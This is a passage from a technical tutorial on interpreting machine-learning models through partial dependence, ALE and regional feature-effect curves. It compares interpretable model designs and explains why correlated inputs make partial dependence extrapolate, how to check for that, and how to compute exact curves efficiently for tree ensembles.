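Almost any split reduces the spread a little, even if the curves differ only at random. REPID and GADGET therefore split a group again only if the improvement is at least some fraction of the previous one, between 0.1 and 0.2 in most of their experiments. This doesn't always prevent unnecessary splits. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* includes a simulation with five correct regions. Splitting on individual curves typically gave five, but splitting on ALE's local slopes typically gave seven with boosted trees and nine with a random forest.

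A split can also use an input that only resembles one involved in the interaction. In another simulation, x₁ and x₂ interact, x₃ is a noisy copy of x₂ that takes part in no interaction, and x₄ is irrelevant. GADGET split on x₃ in every setting and sometimes on x₄. When the inputs were first screened with PINT, the shuffling test described earlier, the splits used only x₁ and x₂. But each screening required training 100 extra models.

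A check that takes less computation for a trained network is to choose the split on half of the cases and measure the reduction in spread on the other half. This exposes splits that fit noise in the sample, but it does not reveal that x₃ is only a stand-in for x₂, because x₃ sorts the curves almost as well. Changing x₂ and x₃ separately in the same cases shows which of them alters the slope of the individual curves. The stand-in may be good enough for describing the existing cases, but it would be wrong to say that x₃ determines how much x₁ affects the network's output.

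Splits can also use the wrong input when x is strongly correlated with the inputs it interacts with. *REPID* proves that such correlation does not influence its splits, but the proof takes the model's function as given, and a network's outputs can be erratic for input combinations that are rare in its training data. In later experiments with GADGET, where two interacting inputs had a correlation of 0.9, splits based on a neural network's individual curves used the wrong one of the two in 30% of runs, while splits based on ALE were right every time. ALE is therefore the safer basis under strong correlation, although it tends to split too often.

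The search can also miss an interaction, because it considers only one split at a time. Suppose the slope of x is z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a split on either variable, both groups still contain equal numbers of slopes of 1 and −1. Neither split reduces the spread, so the search stops, even though splitting on both variables would describe every case perfectly.

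### Letting the parameters vary

Regions work well if the effect of x switches abruptly, but they are wasteful if it changes gradually. Suppose z in f = x + 2xz can take any value between −1 and 1, all equally likely. The slope of x is then 1 + 2z, which runs from −1 to 3. Regions of equal width in z replace this range with a few fixed slopes:

| Regions | Slopes | Interaction variance left out |
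|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 and 2 | 25% |
| 4 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 6% |
| 8 | from −0.75 to 2.75 | 1.6% |

The formula (1 + 2z)x leaves out nothing and has only two numbers. Statisticians call a model of this kind a varying-coefficient model.

To find how the other inputs change the curve, one can fit the original formula to each individual curve and plot the fitted parameters against those inputs. For example, if the curves of price against floor area are logarithms, the price added by each doubling of area might rise steadily with the district's average income, and a second small formula can then describe that rise. The reader needs two plots, one for the effect of floor area and one for how income changes it.

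This works only if the individual fits determine the parameters well. As with the earlier power function with an exponent of 0.01, very different parameters can give nearly the same curve, and a plot of them against z would then be mostly noise. It helps to let only one parameter vary and keep the others the same for all cases. The second formula also needs to stay simple. *NIMO* describes Contextual Lasso, in which a neural network computes the coefficients from the other inputs, so the coefficients themselves then need to be summarized.

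A two-input surface plots the joint partial dependence on x and a second input z, usually as a heatmap. It requires no assumption about how z changes the effect of x. With 1,000 cases and a 50-by-50 grid, it takes 2.5 million evaluations of the network, compared with 50,000 for one curve.

People also find heatmaps hard to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a user study in which 25 participants answered questions about how the hour affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54% right using regional curves and 34% using a main curve with heatmaps. Among the 13 who considered themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%. The study did not properly vary the order of the two formats, so practice could explain part of the difference.

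A surface is also limited to two inputs. In a simulation from the same paper, the curve for one input depends on the signs of two others. A model made of curves and pairwise surfaces reached an R² of 0.71, while one made of regional curves reached 0.99. When the effects of two inputs multiplied instead, the surfaces did slightly better (0.97 against 0.96).

### Products of one-input functions

If the output is g(x) times h(z), every individual curve has the same shape, scaled by a factor h(z). One curve for the shape and one factor per case therefore describe the effect completely. If both functions are positive, the logarithm of the output is a sum, and the methods for additive models apply. But the logarithm cannot be used if h(z) can change sign, and the average curve may then be flat, as it was for f = xz.

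Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, propose a model built for such effects, called Tensor Separation Learning (TSL). It adds up several stages, and each stage is the difference of two products:

f = Σₛ [aₛ Πⱼ pₛⱼ(xⱼ) − bₛ Πⱼ qₛⱼ(xⱼ)]

Here Πⱼ is the product over all inputs, and aₛ and bₛ are weights. The functions p and q each depend on one input and are always positive. Training fits one stage at a time to the errors left by earlier stages. Within a stage, it repeatedly splits one input's range in two and adjusts the functions' values on each side. After each stage, it refits all the weights by least squares.

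The functions are positive, so the effects within a single product can't cancel, and its partial dependence always recovers the shape of each function. Liu and Hiabu use simulated data to show why this is useful. The outcome is x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) plus noise, and 1 + x₃ averages zero, so the partial dependence on x₁ is flat for any accurate model, including theirs. But plotting the positive and negative products separately shows the effect of x₁².

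The price is that simple additive effects become harder to read. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, TSL could write x + z as

¼[(2 + x)(2 + z) − (2 − x)(2 − z)]

An additive model would show two straight lines, but here the reader has to multiply two pairs of functions and subtract one product from the other. A model with ten stages and eight inputs has 160 functions to plot.

Liu and Hiabu compared TSL with tree ensembles on 27 regression datasets, but not with a deep network. Among the models they classed as interpretable, TSL had the lowest error on five datasets, while an older product model with smooth functions had the lowest on 13. With up to ten stages, TSL's typical error on California house prices was about $49,400, compared with $45,000 for unrestricted boosted trees. On a social mobility dataset already known to have multiplicative effects, its error was 9.5, compared with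 17.7 for the boosted trees. On red wine ratings, its error was clearly higher than a random forest's, at 0.64 compared with 0.54. Each dataset had only one training-test split, so small differences in error are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

A product is worth trying when there is a reason to expect one, such as when a price is a rate times an area. For an existing network, one can first check whether the individual curves are stretched copies of one another.

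### Neural additive models and index networks

All the remedies so far except TSL can leave the original network unchanged. The alternative is to train a network whose curves are already part of it. A neural additive model does this by giving each input its own small network and adding the results:

f = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Training adjusts all the small networks together. Running the network for floor area over a range of areas then gives its curve, without any sample of the other inputs. A formula that closely matches this curve also describes the effect of floor area on every prediction. But the model can't represent interactions between inputs, so an extra square metre must change the prediction equally in every district.

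Later versions try to make the model smaller or relax this restriction. Neural basis models build all the curves from one shared set of functions, which saves parameters. GAMI-Net adds small networks for selected pairs of inputs, but only pairs in which at least one input already has its own curve. Adding pairs brings back the two-input surfaces, which are difficult to read.

An additive index network applies its one-input functions to weighted sums of the inputs instead of single inputs:

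f = β₀ + Σₖ gₖ(wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + …)

A sum of curves can represent interactions if each curve is a function of a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, xz equals ¼(x + z)² − ¼(x − z)², which is a sum of two parabolas, one in x + z and one in x − z. Both are easy to draw, but neither shows the effect of x, because changing x changes the position on both horizontal axes. The effect of one input can be read from such a network only if most of the weights are zero.

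### Linear coefficients with corrections

*NIMO* starts from a linear model and lets a neural network correct each coefficient:

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ[1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)]

The correction gⱼ depends on all the inputs except xⱼ (x₋ⱼ) and is zero when those inputs are all zero. The inputs are standardised, so a value of zero is that input's average. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights slightly and solving exactly for the coefficients β. A penalty pushes unneeded coefficients to zero, as in the lasso, a common form of linear regression.

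On simulated data with 200 training cases, the mean squared errors were as follows:

| Data | Inputs | Lasso | Unrestricted network | NIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Nonlinear, setting 1 | 5 | 3.16 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Nonlinear, setting 2 | 10 | 3.34 | 1.48 | 0.22 |
| Nonlinear, setting 3 | 50 | 13.12 | 13.72 | 0.33 |

These are large improvements over the unrestricted network, but the researchers generated the data from formulas of the same form as their model. The advantage disappeared on real data. For 442 diabetes patients, all the methods, including the lasso, had similar errors. For Boston house prices, NIMO did about as well as the unrestricted network and much better than the lasso.

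NIMO's coefficients are also less informative than they look. One of the paper's examples is

y = 3x₁[1 + tanh(10x₂)] − 3x₂[1 + sin(−2x₁)]

The model correctly estimates a coefficient of 3 for x₁, but this equals the slope only when x₂ is exactly average. Near x₁ = 0, the slope is about 12 if x₂ = 1 and about −6 if x₂ = −1, partly because x₁ also changes the coefficient of x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₂ is symmetric around zero, the partial dependence curve also has a slope of 3. In this example, readers learn no more about individual cases from the built-in coefficient than they would from that curve.

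The model also leaves out effects such as x₁², because no correction may depend on its own input. Analysts can add x₁² as another input, but they have to know in advance that it is needed.

### Regional curves as a model

CALM, short for Conditionally Additive Local Models, turns regional curves into the predictor itself. It comes from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the paper with the user study. Its prediction is a sum with one term per input, but each input can have several curves, and the other inputs determine which one applies:

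f = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ^(r)(xⱼ)

where r is the region of input j that the case falls into. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum gives the log-odds. Training goes as follows:

1. Train an unrestricted model on the data. The researchers used XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, but a neural network would also work.
2. For inputs whose individual curves differ most, find regions with a tree much like REPID's.
3. Keep a tree only if it noticeably improves how well the sum of regional curves reproduces the unrestricted model.
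4. Fit new curves in the chosen regions to the real outcomes.

Step 3 deals with the double counting described earlier. If the hour and the type of day interact, each may get a tree that splits on the other, although one tree is enough.

In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 in the morning, it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The hour also determines which curves apply to the temperature and the year, and the model switches between those curves between 6 and 7 in the morning. Moving a case across that boundary adds another 36 to 334 rentals that the hour's own curve doesn't show. CALM marks such boundaries with a dotted line, so a reader at least knows where the curve is incomplete.

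The researchers tested CALM on 14 regression and 10 classification datasets. They counted two models as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than the variation between test folds:

| Compared with | Regression: CALM at least as good | Classification: CALM at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 14 of 14 | 10 of 10 |
| Boosted additive trees | 14 of 14 | 10 of 10 |
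| Boosted trees with pairwise surfaces | 6 of 14 | 7 of 10 |
| Unrestricted XGBoost | 3 of 14 | 6 of 10 |

Where XGBoost beat the boosted additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. It needed only about eight more curves than an additive model, while the model with surfaces needed about 15 surfaces. Allowing three levels of conditions instead of two closed about half the gap in regression but doubled the number of conditions. Since the unrestricted model was XGBoost, these results don't directly show how much accuracy one would lose by replacing a deep network.

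### Training under a partial dependence constraint

The networks above restrict the form of the function. Claes and colleagues, whose choice of grid came up earlier, instead keep an ordinary network and add a term to what it minimises during training:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × gap between partial dependence and formula

Both parts are average squared differences, and λ sets how much the formula matters. If only the family of formulas is known, training alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the formula's parameters. The formula is first fitted to the outcomes, and later updates move it towards the network's partial dependence.

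This was tested on the standard ten-input test function from the previous section. The formula had the form of a sine of the product of the two interacting inputs. With 300, 150 or 50 training cases, the constrained networks predicted better than the same network without the constraint. The constraint also helped when cases with the first input above 0.75 appeared in the test data but not in the training data.

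So a constraint does not have to reduce accuracy, at least when the formula comes from the correct family, as it did here. A wrong family would pull the average curve towards the wrong shape.

The constraint also applies only to the average curve, so the individual curves still need checking after training. An auditor should know about the constraint, because a network trained to have a certain average curve will tend to have it whether or not the data support it.

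### Whether to replace the network

The best argument for models with built-in curves is that the curves always match the model. If a bank's neural additive model has an income curve that only rises, no applicant's score can fall because of a higher income. With an unrestricted network, the bank would have to check many individual curves and could still miss an exception. NIMO and the constrained networks also show that a restriction can improve accuracy when data are scarce and the restriction is roughly right.

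However, a new model does not explain the old one. If an applicant asks why the bank's network rejected them last year, the bank can't answer using the curves of a model trained this year. Replacing the network is also difficult when the inputs are not a fixed list of quantities. An amount of money in a prompt can serve as x, but nobody can write a language model's output as a readable sum of curves over everything else in the prompt.

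For tabular data, the question is easy to test, so I would train both models and compare them on the same held-out cases rather than decide on principle.

If the network and the simpler model have about the same error, there is little reason to keep the network, which is harder to interpret. If the network's error is much lower, it is probably using interactions between inputs that the simpler model can't represent, and a set of readable curves would leave those out too.

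Built-in curves can also be poorly determined when inputs are correlated. Take f = x + z again, where both inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. An additive model that learned 1.5x + 0.5z instead would still reproduce 98.7% of the variance of the correct output. With independent inputs, it would reproduce only 75%, and training would easily correct the mistake. With correlated inputs and noisy outcomes, one training run might give x a slope of 1.5 and the next 0.8, with almost no difference in accuracy.

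Products have the same problem. Liu and Hiabu describe data in which two inputs are always either both negative or both positive. Among the negative cases, doubling one input's function and halving the other's changes both curves but none of the predictions, so no amount of such data can show which pair of curves is right. Noisy outcomes add to the ambiguity, and Liu and Hiabu warn against treating the fitted functions as unique.

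The regions can also change when CALM is retrained. Across five retrainings on overlapping parts of each dataset, 71% of the inputs had the same conditions every time. That figure includes inputs that never got a split, so agreement on the splits may be lower.

A built-in curve is therefore exact for the model it belongs to, but it can still misrepresent the input's effect in the data, so the earlier advice to train several networks and compare their curves still applies. Some combinations of effects may be stable across networks even when the separate curves are not. In the example, x + z and 1.5x + 0.5z give each input a different effect, but both rise by 2 when x and z each rise by 1.

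## Correlated inputs and queries outside the data

Suppose a network predicts adults' blood pressure from their weight, height and age. To compute the partial dependence on weight at 30 kilograms, we set the weight of every adult in the sample to 30 kilograms, including those who are two metres tall. The network's prediction for such an impossible person counts as much in the average as its prediction for a tiny adult who might really weigh that little. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention other impossible cases, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

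Training hardly constrains the network's predictions for someone who is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, because it adjusts the network's parameters to reduce error on the training cases, and those include no such person. Two networks can be equally accurate for everyone in the data and still make very different predictions for that person.

These combinations can make up most of a partial dependence curve. Take two standard normal inputs x and z with a correlation of 0.9, as in earlier examples. For a given z, the expected value of x is 0.9z, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Only about 5% of real cases have an x more than two of these standard deviations from the expected value. If we call a query unsupported when it lies outside those limits, the shares are much higher for partial dependence:

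| x set to | Unsupported queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 99% |

### When impossible combinations do harm

Impossible combinations don't distort the curve if the network is additive, meaning that its predicted blood pressure is the sum of one part that depends on weight and another that depends on height and age. The network learned both parts from real people, and averaging over impossible combinations still gives the weight part plus a constant. Apley similarly accepts that a simple parametric model of the correct form might extrapolate reliably, but doesn't expect this of flexible models.

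The trouble starts when the network has learned interactions. Compare two networks for the correlated inputs above:

- Network A outputs x.
- Network B outputs x + 0.5(x − z)².

In real cases x and z are close together, so the extra term in B is small. It averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while the output of A has a standard deviation of 1. With noisy outcomes, training might produce either network. But A's partial dependence is a straight line, while B's is x + 0.5x² + 0.5, which falls until x = −1 and then rises increasingly steeply. A quadratic formula would fit B's curve exactly.

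The parabola appears because the extra term is 0.5x² − xz + 0.5z². Near the data, these three parts almost cancel. Averaging over every z removes the interaction −xz, because z has mean zero, so nothing cancels the curve 0.5x².

The parabola still correctly describes how network B's average output would change if someone fed it strange inputs. Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation as the right choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data, which might interest an engineer worried about faulty sensors. But the parabola is a poor description of how B responds to the cases it receives in practice.

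Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against partial dependence whenever inputs are highly correlated. That is a sensible default, though stricter than necessary for a nearly additive network. Partial dependence is also risky in audits. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) show in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that someone can alter a model so that its partial dependence looks harmless while almost all its predictions for real cases stay the same.

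### Shuffled inputs in simulations

*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) makes the best-known argument against such queries. It mainly criticizes permutation importance, which shuffles x and so pairs each z with the x from some other case. Partial dependence creates the same kind of artificial case, and the criticism covers both.

One of their simulations has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five inputs each have a weight of 1. Only the first two are correlated with each other, at either 0 or 0.9. Raising the correlation to 0.9 increased the permutation importance of both inputs in flexible models, although their weights had not changed. It did not affect their importance in linear models. The paper's 2019 version proves that in a linear model fitted by least squares, an input's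 expected importance depends only on its coefficient and its own spread.

In another simulation, the researchers trained 100 small neural networks on data in which the outcome was x₁ plus noise, while x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. Individual curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data. Elsewhere they could be far from it, and the networks disagreed with one another much more. Someone with only one network would see a smooth curve, with no sign that another training run might have produced one that bent the other way.

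The researchers recommend measures that require training another model, such as one without x. These measures lower the importance of correlated inputs instead of raising it. In a linear model with two normally distributed inputs that have a correlation of 0.9, the importance of each falls to 19% of what it would be without correlation, because the other input supplies most of the same information.

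Whether researchers reuse or retrain a model after shuffling an input can change which inputs they decide to keep. In a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs, temperature looked important when the researchers shuffled it and reused the forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Someone selecting inputs by the first measure might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

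However, a retrained model shows how much x adds beyond the other inputs, which differs from how the existing network uses x. Hooker and colleagues do not offer an equally simple replacement for curves.

### Dependence without correlation

Partial dependence can query the network outside the data even when the inputs have a low correlation coefficient. If x is symmetric around zero and z = x², their correlation is 0, but setting x to 2 in a case where z is 1 creates an impossible combination. Molnar and colleagues list mistaking low correlation for independence among their pitfalls and recommend using at least one measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.

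Checking inputs in pairs may still miss dependence among three or more of them. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but four of their eight possible combinations never occur. It is safer to check whether all the other inputs together can predict x.

*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting importance scores that extrapolation has made unreliable. Its simulations include a pair of inputs that are dependent but uncorrelated. Importance scores and curves are computed from similar artificial cases, though the test covers only the scores.

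Another pitfall is switching to a conditional method but interpreting the result in the same way. The conditional mean avoids extrapolation, but it mixes in the effects of correlated inputs, so it can show an effect of x even when the network ignores x.

### The width of a particle jet

Vent and colleagues, whose formulas for quark and gluon jets appeared earlier, ran into this problem with Shapley values. They trained a classifier on four measurements of each jet: its number of particles, its width, how its momentum is shared among the particles, and how its energy is spread. Narrow jets are typical of quarks, but the Shapley values for width indicated that narrowness was evidence for a gluon.

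The researchers blame the attribution method rather than the classifier. To calculate what the classifier would predict from only some inputs, the usual software fills in the rest from their overall distribution, much as partial dependence does. Because width and particle number are correlated, this pairs narrow widths with particle numbers that narrow jets seldom have.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. According to the paper, the classifier had also learned that narrow jets with many particles are characteristic of gluons. So part of the surprising direction could be a real effect of width among jets with many particles. An ALE curve for width would help show whether it is, because it uses only small changes to real jets.

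Vent and colleagues then replaced width with a ratio that also describes how energy spreads around the jet's axis but has little correlation with the number of particles. The new input had a straightforward direction, and the classifier's AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.872. This solved the problem for that input, but it required a new classifier and did not change what the old one had learned about width.

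The other inputs were still correlated. The momentum measure was strongly anti-correlated with the number of particles, and the researchers consider its Shapley values misleading for the same reason. In a larger set of correlated inputs, the energy measure reversed direction.

They got clear results only with three nearly uncorrelated inputs, which gave an AUC of 0.865. One of the three is fragmentation entropy multiplied by a ratio of two energy measures, with corrections for particle number and width. A curve for that input may be reliable, but few readers could picture what a one-unit increase in it means.

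### Restricting the range

Trimming the extremes of x helps, but it can't solve the problem alone, because a third of the queries in the earlier table were unsupported even at x = 0, the most typical value.

Setting a different range for each case is more effective. The individual curve for weight might run from 60 to 140 kilograms for a two-metre adult, and from 40 to 90 for someone of 1.5 metres. Hooker and colleagues draw the supported part of each individual curve as a solid line. In their simulation, they knew how the inputs were related, so they could calculate the limits. With real data, someone has to estimate which values of x are realistic for a given z, which is hard when z contains many inputs.

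Borgonovo and colleagues examine a method that generates realistic values of x by predicting x from z and adding the prediction error from another case. With two uniform inputs and a correlation of 0.95, some of the generated points still fell outside the data. The points stayed inside when the researchers first converted each input to a normal distribution, then converted the results back. They prove that this reproduces the original distribution, but only if the converted inputs are jointly normal.

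The supported parts are safe to examine one by one, but averaging them introduces a new error, which ALE avoids. For f = x + z with a correlation of 0.9 between x and z, the average over supported queries rises by about 1.9 instead of 1 between x = 1 and x = 2, because it mixes in the effect of z, as the conditional mean does.

### ALE and the width of its bins

ALE moves each case only to the edges of its own bin. When the bins are narrow, it gives x + 0.05x² plus a constant for network B, so the false bend is a tenth as large as in partial dependence.

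How close the queries stay to the data depends on the width of the bins. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that if x runs from 0 to 1 and there are K bins of equal width, no case moves by more than 1/K. Quantile bins have no such limit, because they are wide where data are scarce. With 1,000 cases of a standard normal x and ten quantile bins, the top bin runs from 1.28 to about 3.2. If x and z have a correlation of 0.9, a typical case at the lower edge of that bin has a z of about 1.2, and an x of 3.2 is about five standard deviations above the value expected for that z. With 50 bins, the corresponding figure is still about 3.5.

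More bins reduce the extrapolation but make the curve noisier. Heiß and colleagues note that ALE converges to its theoretical curve only if the number of cases grows fast enough relative to the number of bins. It therefore makes sense to use as many bins as the sample allows and leave the most extreme values of x out of the curve.

DALE, the gradient-based method of Gkolemis and colleagues, uses no artificial cases, but it can miss bends between the real ones. *RHALE* (2023) adds bins of varying width, because equal widths can be too coarse in one part of the range and too noisy in another.

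ALE also has a limit that no choice of bins removes, because it adds up small changes observed in different cases. For f = xz, this gave a curved line although the line for each case was straight. In the blood-pressure example, the slope near 50 kilograms comes mostly from short people and the slope near 120 mostly from tall people, so the total from 50 to 120 kilograms does not predict what would happen to any one person over that range.

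### Grouping and transforming inputs

If two inputs nearly always change together, one can estimate their joint effect instead. For the blood-pressure network, height and weight could increase together along a path from small adults to large ones. Each point on that path describes a person who could exist, but the curve no longer separates the effect of weight from that of height.

Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, shows how to vary combinations of inputs without retraining the model. The analyst describes each case in new coordinates, such as the average of several inputs and the differences between them, varies one coordinate, and converts the result back into the original inputs before running the model.

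Brenning applied this to a random forest that detects rock glaciers, slowly creeping masses of frozen debris, at 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes. The forest used 46 inputs, 40 of which described the texture of satellite images and were often strongly correlated with one another. The 40 separate curves for these texture inputs showed no pattern that was easy to describe. The curve for their first principal component, roughly their average, was easier to read, with the predicted probability of a rock glacier rising as the striped texture got stronger. Later components were harder to describe.

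Principal components are uncorrelated, but they are independent only for some distributions, such as the normal. Varying one component can therefore still create impossible cases.

Brenning also offers a version for a single input x, which keeps x and replaces every other input with the part that x does not linearly predict. For f = x + z, the new second input is w = z − 0.9x, so the function becomes 1.9x + w. The curve for x then has a slope of 1.9, the same as the conditional mean, so it does not show the effect of x with z held fixed.

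### Checking the queries

Since the individual curves already consist of separate queries, one can check the support for each:

1. Train a model to predict x from z on the real cases, and calculate the standard deviation of its errors on cases it was not trained on.
2. For each query, subtract the predicted x from the x in the query, and divide by that standard deviation.
3. Mark the query as unsupported if the result is above 2 or below −2.
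4. Report the share of unsupported queries at each grid value, next to the curve.

This takes no further evaluations of the network. The cut-off of 2 is a convention, and it works poorly if the errors are much larger for some cases than for others. An alternative is to compare the distance from each query to the nearest real case with the usual distance between neighbouring real cases. These distances depend on how one scales the inputs and become less informative as the number of inputs grows.

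A query far from the data does no harm if the network is additive there, so it also helps to test whether the curves are distorted. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) add up the partial dependence curves of all the inputs and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's output on new cases. They then fit a weight for each curve by least squares. They prove that if the inputs are independent and the sample is large enough, no weights do better than giving every curve a weight of 1. A clear improvement from fitting the weights is therefore a sign that the inputs are dependent.

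For network B, the plain sum has a fidelity of −77%, which is worse than predicting the same number for every case. Refitting raises it to 84%, with weights of 0.85 for the curve of x and −0.68 for the curve of z. The negative weight is itself a warning, because it turns the curve of z upside down. An additive network would gain nothing from refitting under any correlation, so the test responds only to dependence that distorts the curves. The test's drawback is that it needs a curve for every input, even if only one is of interest.

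Selbæk and Hammer also compared the summed partial dependence curves with summaries built in the same way from ALE, Shapley values and local linear models. On real datasets, 48% of these alternatives reproduced the model better than the sums did.

Another option is to fit an additive model directly to the network's outputs for the real cases. For network B, the resulting curve for x is x + 0.003x² plus a constant, which is practically a straight line. This method never queries the network outside the data, but if two inputs are strongly correlated, it can be hard to divide an effect between them, as with the additive models in the previous section.

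If these curves agree, the correlation probably hasn't distorted them much. If only partial dependence bends, and it bends where most queries fall outside the data, the fitted formula should not include the bend. Sometimes part of the range has too little data to support any curve. For example, if hardly anyone in the sample weighs less than 45 kilograms, the curve should stop at 45 instead of continuing to 30.

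## How the task differs for tree ensembles

Computing partial dependence for a deep network requires evaluating the network repeatedly, one altered case at a time. With a decision tree, a program can use the splits to find the values of x at which the prediction changes and the cases that each branch covers. Partial dependence therefore takes much less time to compute for a tree ensemble. The curve also has a different shape, which affects the choice of formula.

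### Passing through the tree with weights

Friedman introduced a shortcut for trees in the same 2001 paper as partial dependence itself. To get the value of the curve at one x, it passes through the tree once:

1. Start at the first question with a weight of 1.
2. At a question about x, follow the branch that the chosen value belongs to and keep the weight.
3. At a question about another input, follow both branches. Multiply the weight on each branch by the share of training cases at that point that went that way.
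4. Multiply the prediction of each final group, or leaf, by the weight that arrives there, and add up the results.

An ensemble then adds or averages its trees' results, just as it does with their predictions. With 1,000 cases and 50 grid values, direct averaging sends 50,000 altered cases through every tree, while the shortcut needs only 50 passes through each tree, however many cases there are.

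The house prices from the first section show how it works and where it goes wrong. Suppose there are 500 big houses, 400 of them in the good district, and 500 small houses, 100 of them in the good district. A tree with two splits first splits the houses by size. It predicts 160,000 for the small houses, which is their average price. It then splits the big houses by district and predicts 400,000 in the good one and 250,000 in the bad one.

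For the value "big", direct averaging sets all 1,000 houses to big. Half are in the good district, so the average prediction is 325,000. The shortcut follows the "big" branch with a weight of 1, then splits that weight at the district question in proportion to the training cases that reached it. Of those cases, 80% are in the good district, so the shortcut returns 0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 250,000, or 370,000.

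| Input set to | Direct averaging | Weighted pass |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Big | 325,000 | 370,000 |
| Bad district | 205,000 | 205,000 |
| Good district | 280,000 | 280,000 |

The weighted pass overstates the effect of size because the question about size comes first, so the shares at the later question describe only the big houses. The effect of the district is correct because the shares at the first question describe all the houses. In general, the pass is exact if no question about x comes before a question about another input. It is also nearly exact if the inputs are independent and there are many cases.

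*Partial Dependence Trees*, an undated blog post, finds the same pattern in a small tree that predicts survival on the Titanic. For adult men, direct averaging gives a survival probability of 16.9% and the weighted pass gives 16.4%. For everyone else, the figures are 70.7% and 71.8%. The two methods agree exactly on the effect of travelling first class. The post's conclusion that the weighted pass computes the conditional mean is true only for some inputs. In the house example, the weighted pass gives 370,000 for big houses, which is the average prediction for the houses that are actually big. For houses in the good district, it gives 280,000, but the conditional mean is 352,000.

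A worse problem is that the result depends on how the tree's splits are arranged. A tree that splits on district first, and then on size in both branches, can give every house the same prediction as before, but the weighted pass now gets the effect of size right and the effect of district wrong. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) construct two such trees with identical predictions. At one value of x, the weighted pass returns 5 for one tree and the correct value, −0.5, for the other. They prove that more data does not remove the error.

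This matters in practice because popular software uses the shortcut by default. According to scikit-learn's user guide page *Partial dependence plots*, the library defaults to the weighted pass for tree models that support it and to direct averaging for everything else. The guide explains that the two methods can disagree when inputs are correlated because they treat unlikely combinations of inputs differently. But they also disagree in the example, where every combination of size and district describes at least 100 houses.

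### Exact curves from one pass over the data

The correct value for a single tree is

PD(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ · Iⱼ(x) · pⱼ

Here cⱼ is the prediction of leaf j. Iⱼ(x) is 1 if x satisfies that leaf's conditions on x, and 0 otherwise. The last factor, pⱼ, is the share of all cases whose other inputs satisfy the remaining conditions. For the leaf containing big houses in the good district, pⱼ is 0.5, because half of all houses are in that district. The weighted pass uses 0.8 instead.

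Since pⱼ does not depend on the value of x, one pass over the cases is enough for any number of grid values. Liu and colleagues use this fact in their algorithm, FastPD. It first sends the cases down each tree and records which of them would reach each leaf if the splits on certain inputs were ignored. It then looks up the resulting shares to compute each value of the curve.

One test compared direct averaging with FastPD for computing partial dependence for every subset of seven inputs, using 20 trees and 8,000 cases. Direct averaging took 3.8 hours and FastPD took 1.3 seconds. With 1,000 cases, direct averaging took under four minutes, so eight times as many cases took about 63 times as long. FastPD's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cases.

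In 33 of 96 real datasets, the weighted pass differed from the exact result by more than 30% on the importance of at least one of the leading main effects and interactions. Exact computation on a random sample of 100 cases was off by that much in only nine datasets, so anyone short of time is better off sampling cases than using the weighted pass.

*WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) speeds up the exact calculation further. The algorithm turns each path from the first question to a leaf into a weighted logical condition, based on whether each input on the path takes the chosen value or keeps its values from the data. Adding up the conditions in which only x takes the chosen value gives the partial dependence.

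The time needed to compute one curve for every input grows as follows, where n is the number of cases, k the number of grid values, f the number of inputs, T the number of trees, D their depth, L the number of leaves per tree and F the largest number of inputs in one tree:

| Method | Growth of the computing time |
|---|---|
| Direct averaging | k · f · n · T · D |
| FastPD | T · 2ᴰ · F · (n + k) |
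| WOODELF++ | n · T · L + k · T · L · D + T · L · 2ᴰ · D |

The running time of direct averaging grows with the number of cases times the number of grid values. The other two methods avoid this product, but their running time includes a factor of 2ᴰ, where D is the tree depth, so they suit shallow trees. In WOODELF++'s timings, each extra level of depth roughly doubled the running time once the trees were deep.

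Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 inputs, using 100 trees with up to six levels of questions. These are the times for all inputs together, without a graphics processor:

| Task | Direct averaging in scikit-learn | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 values per input | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 100 values per input | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
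| Every pair of inputs, 5 values each | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

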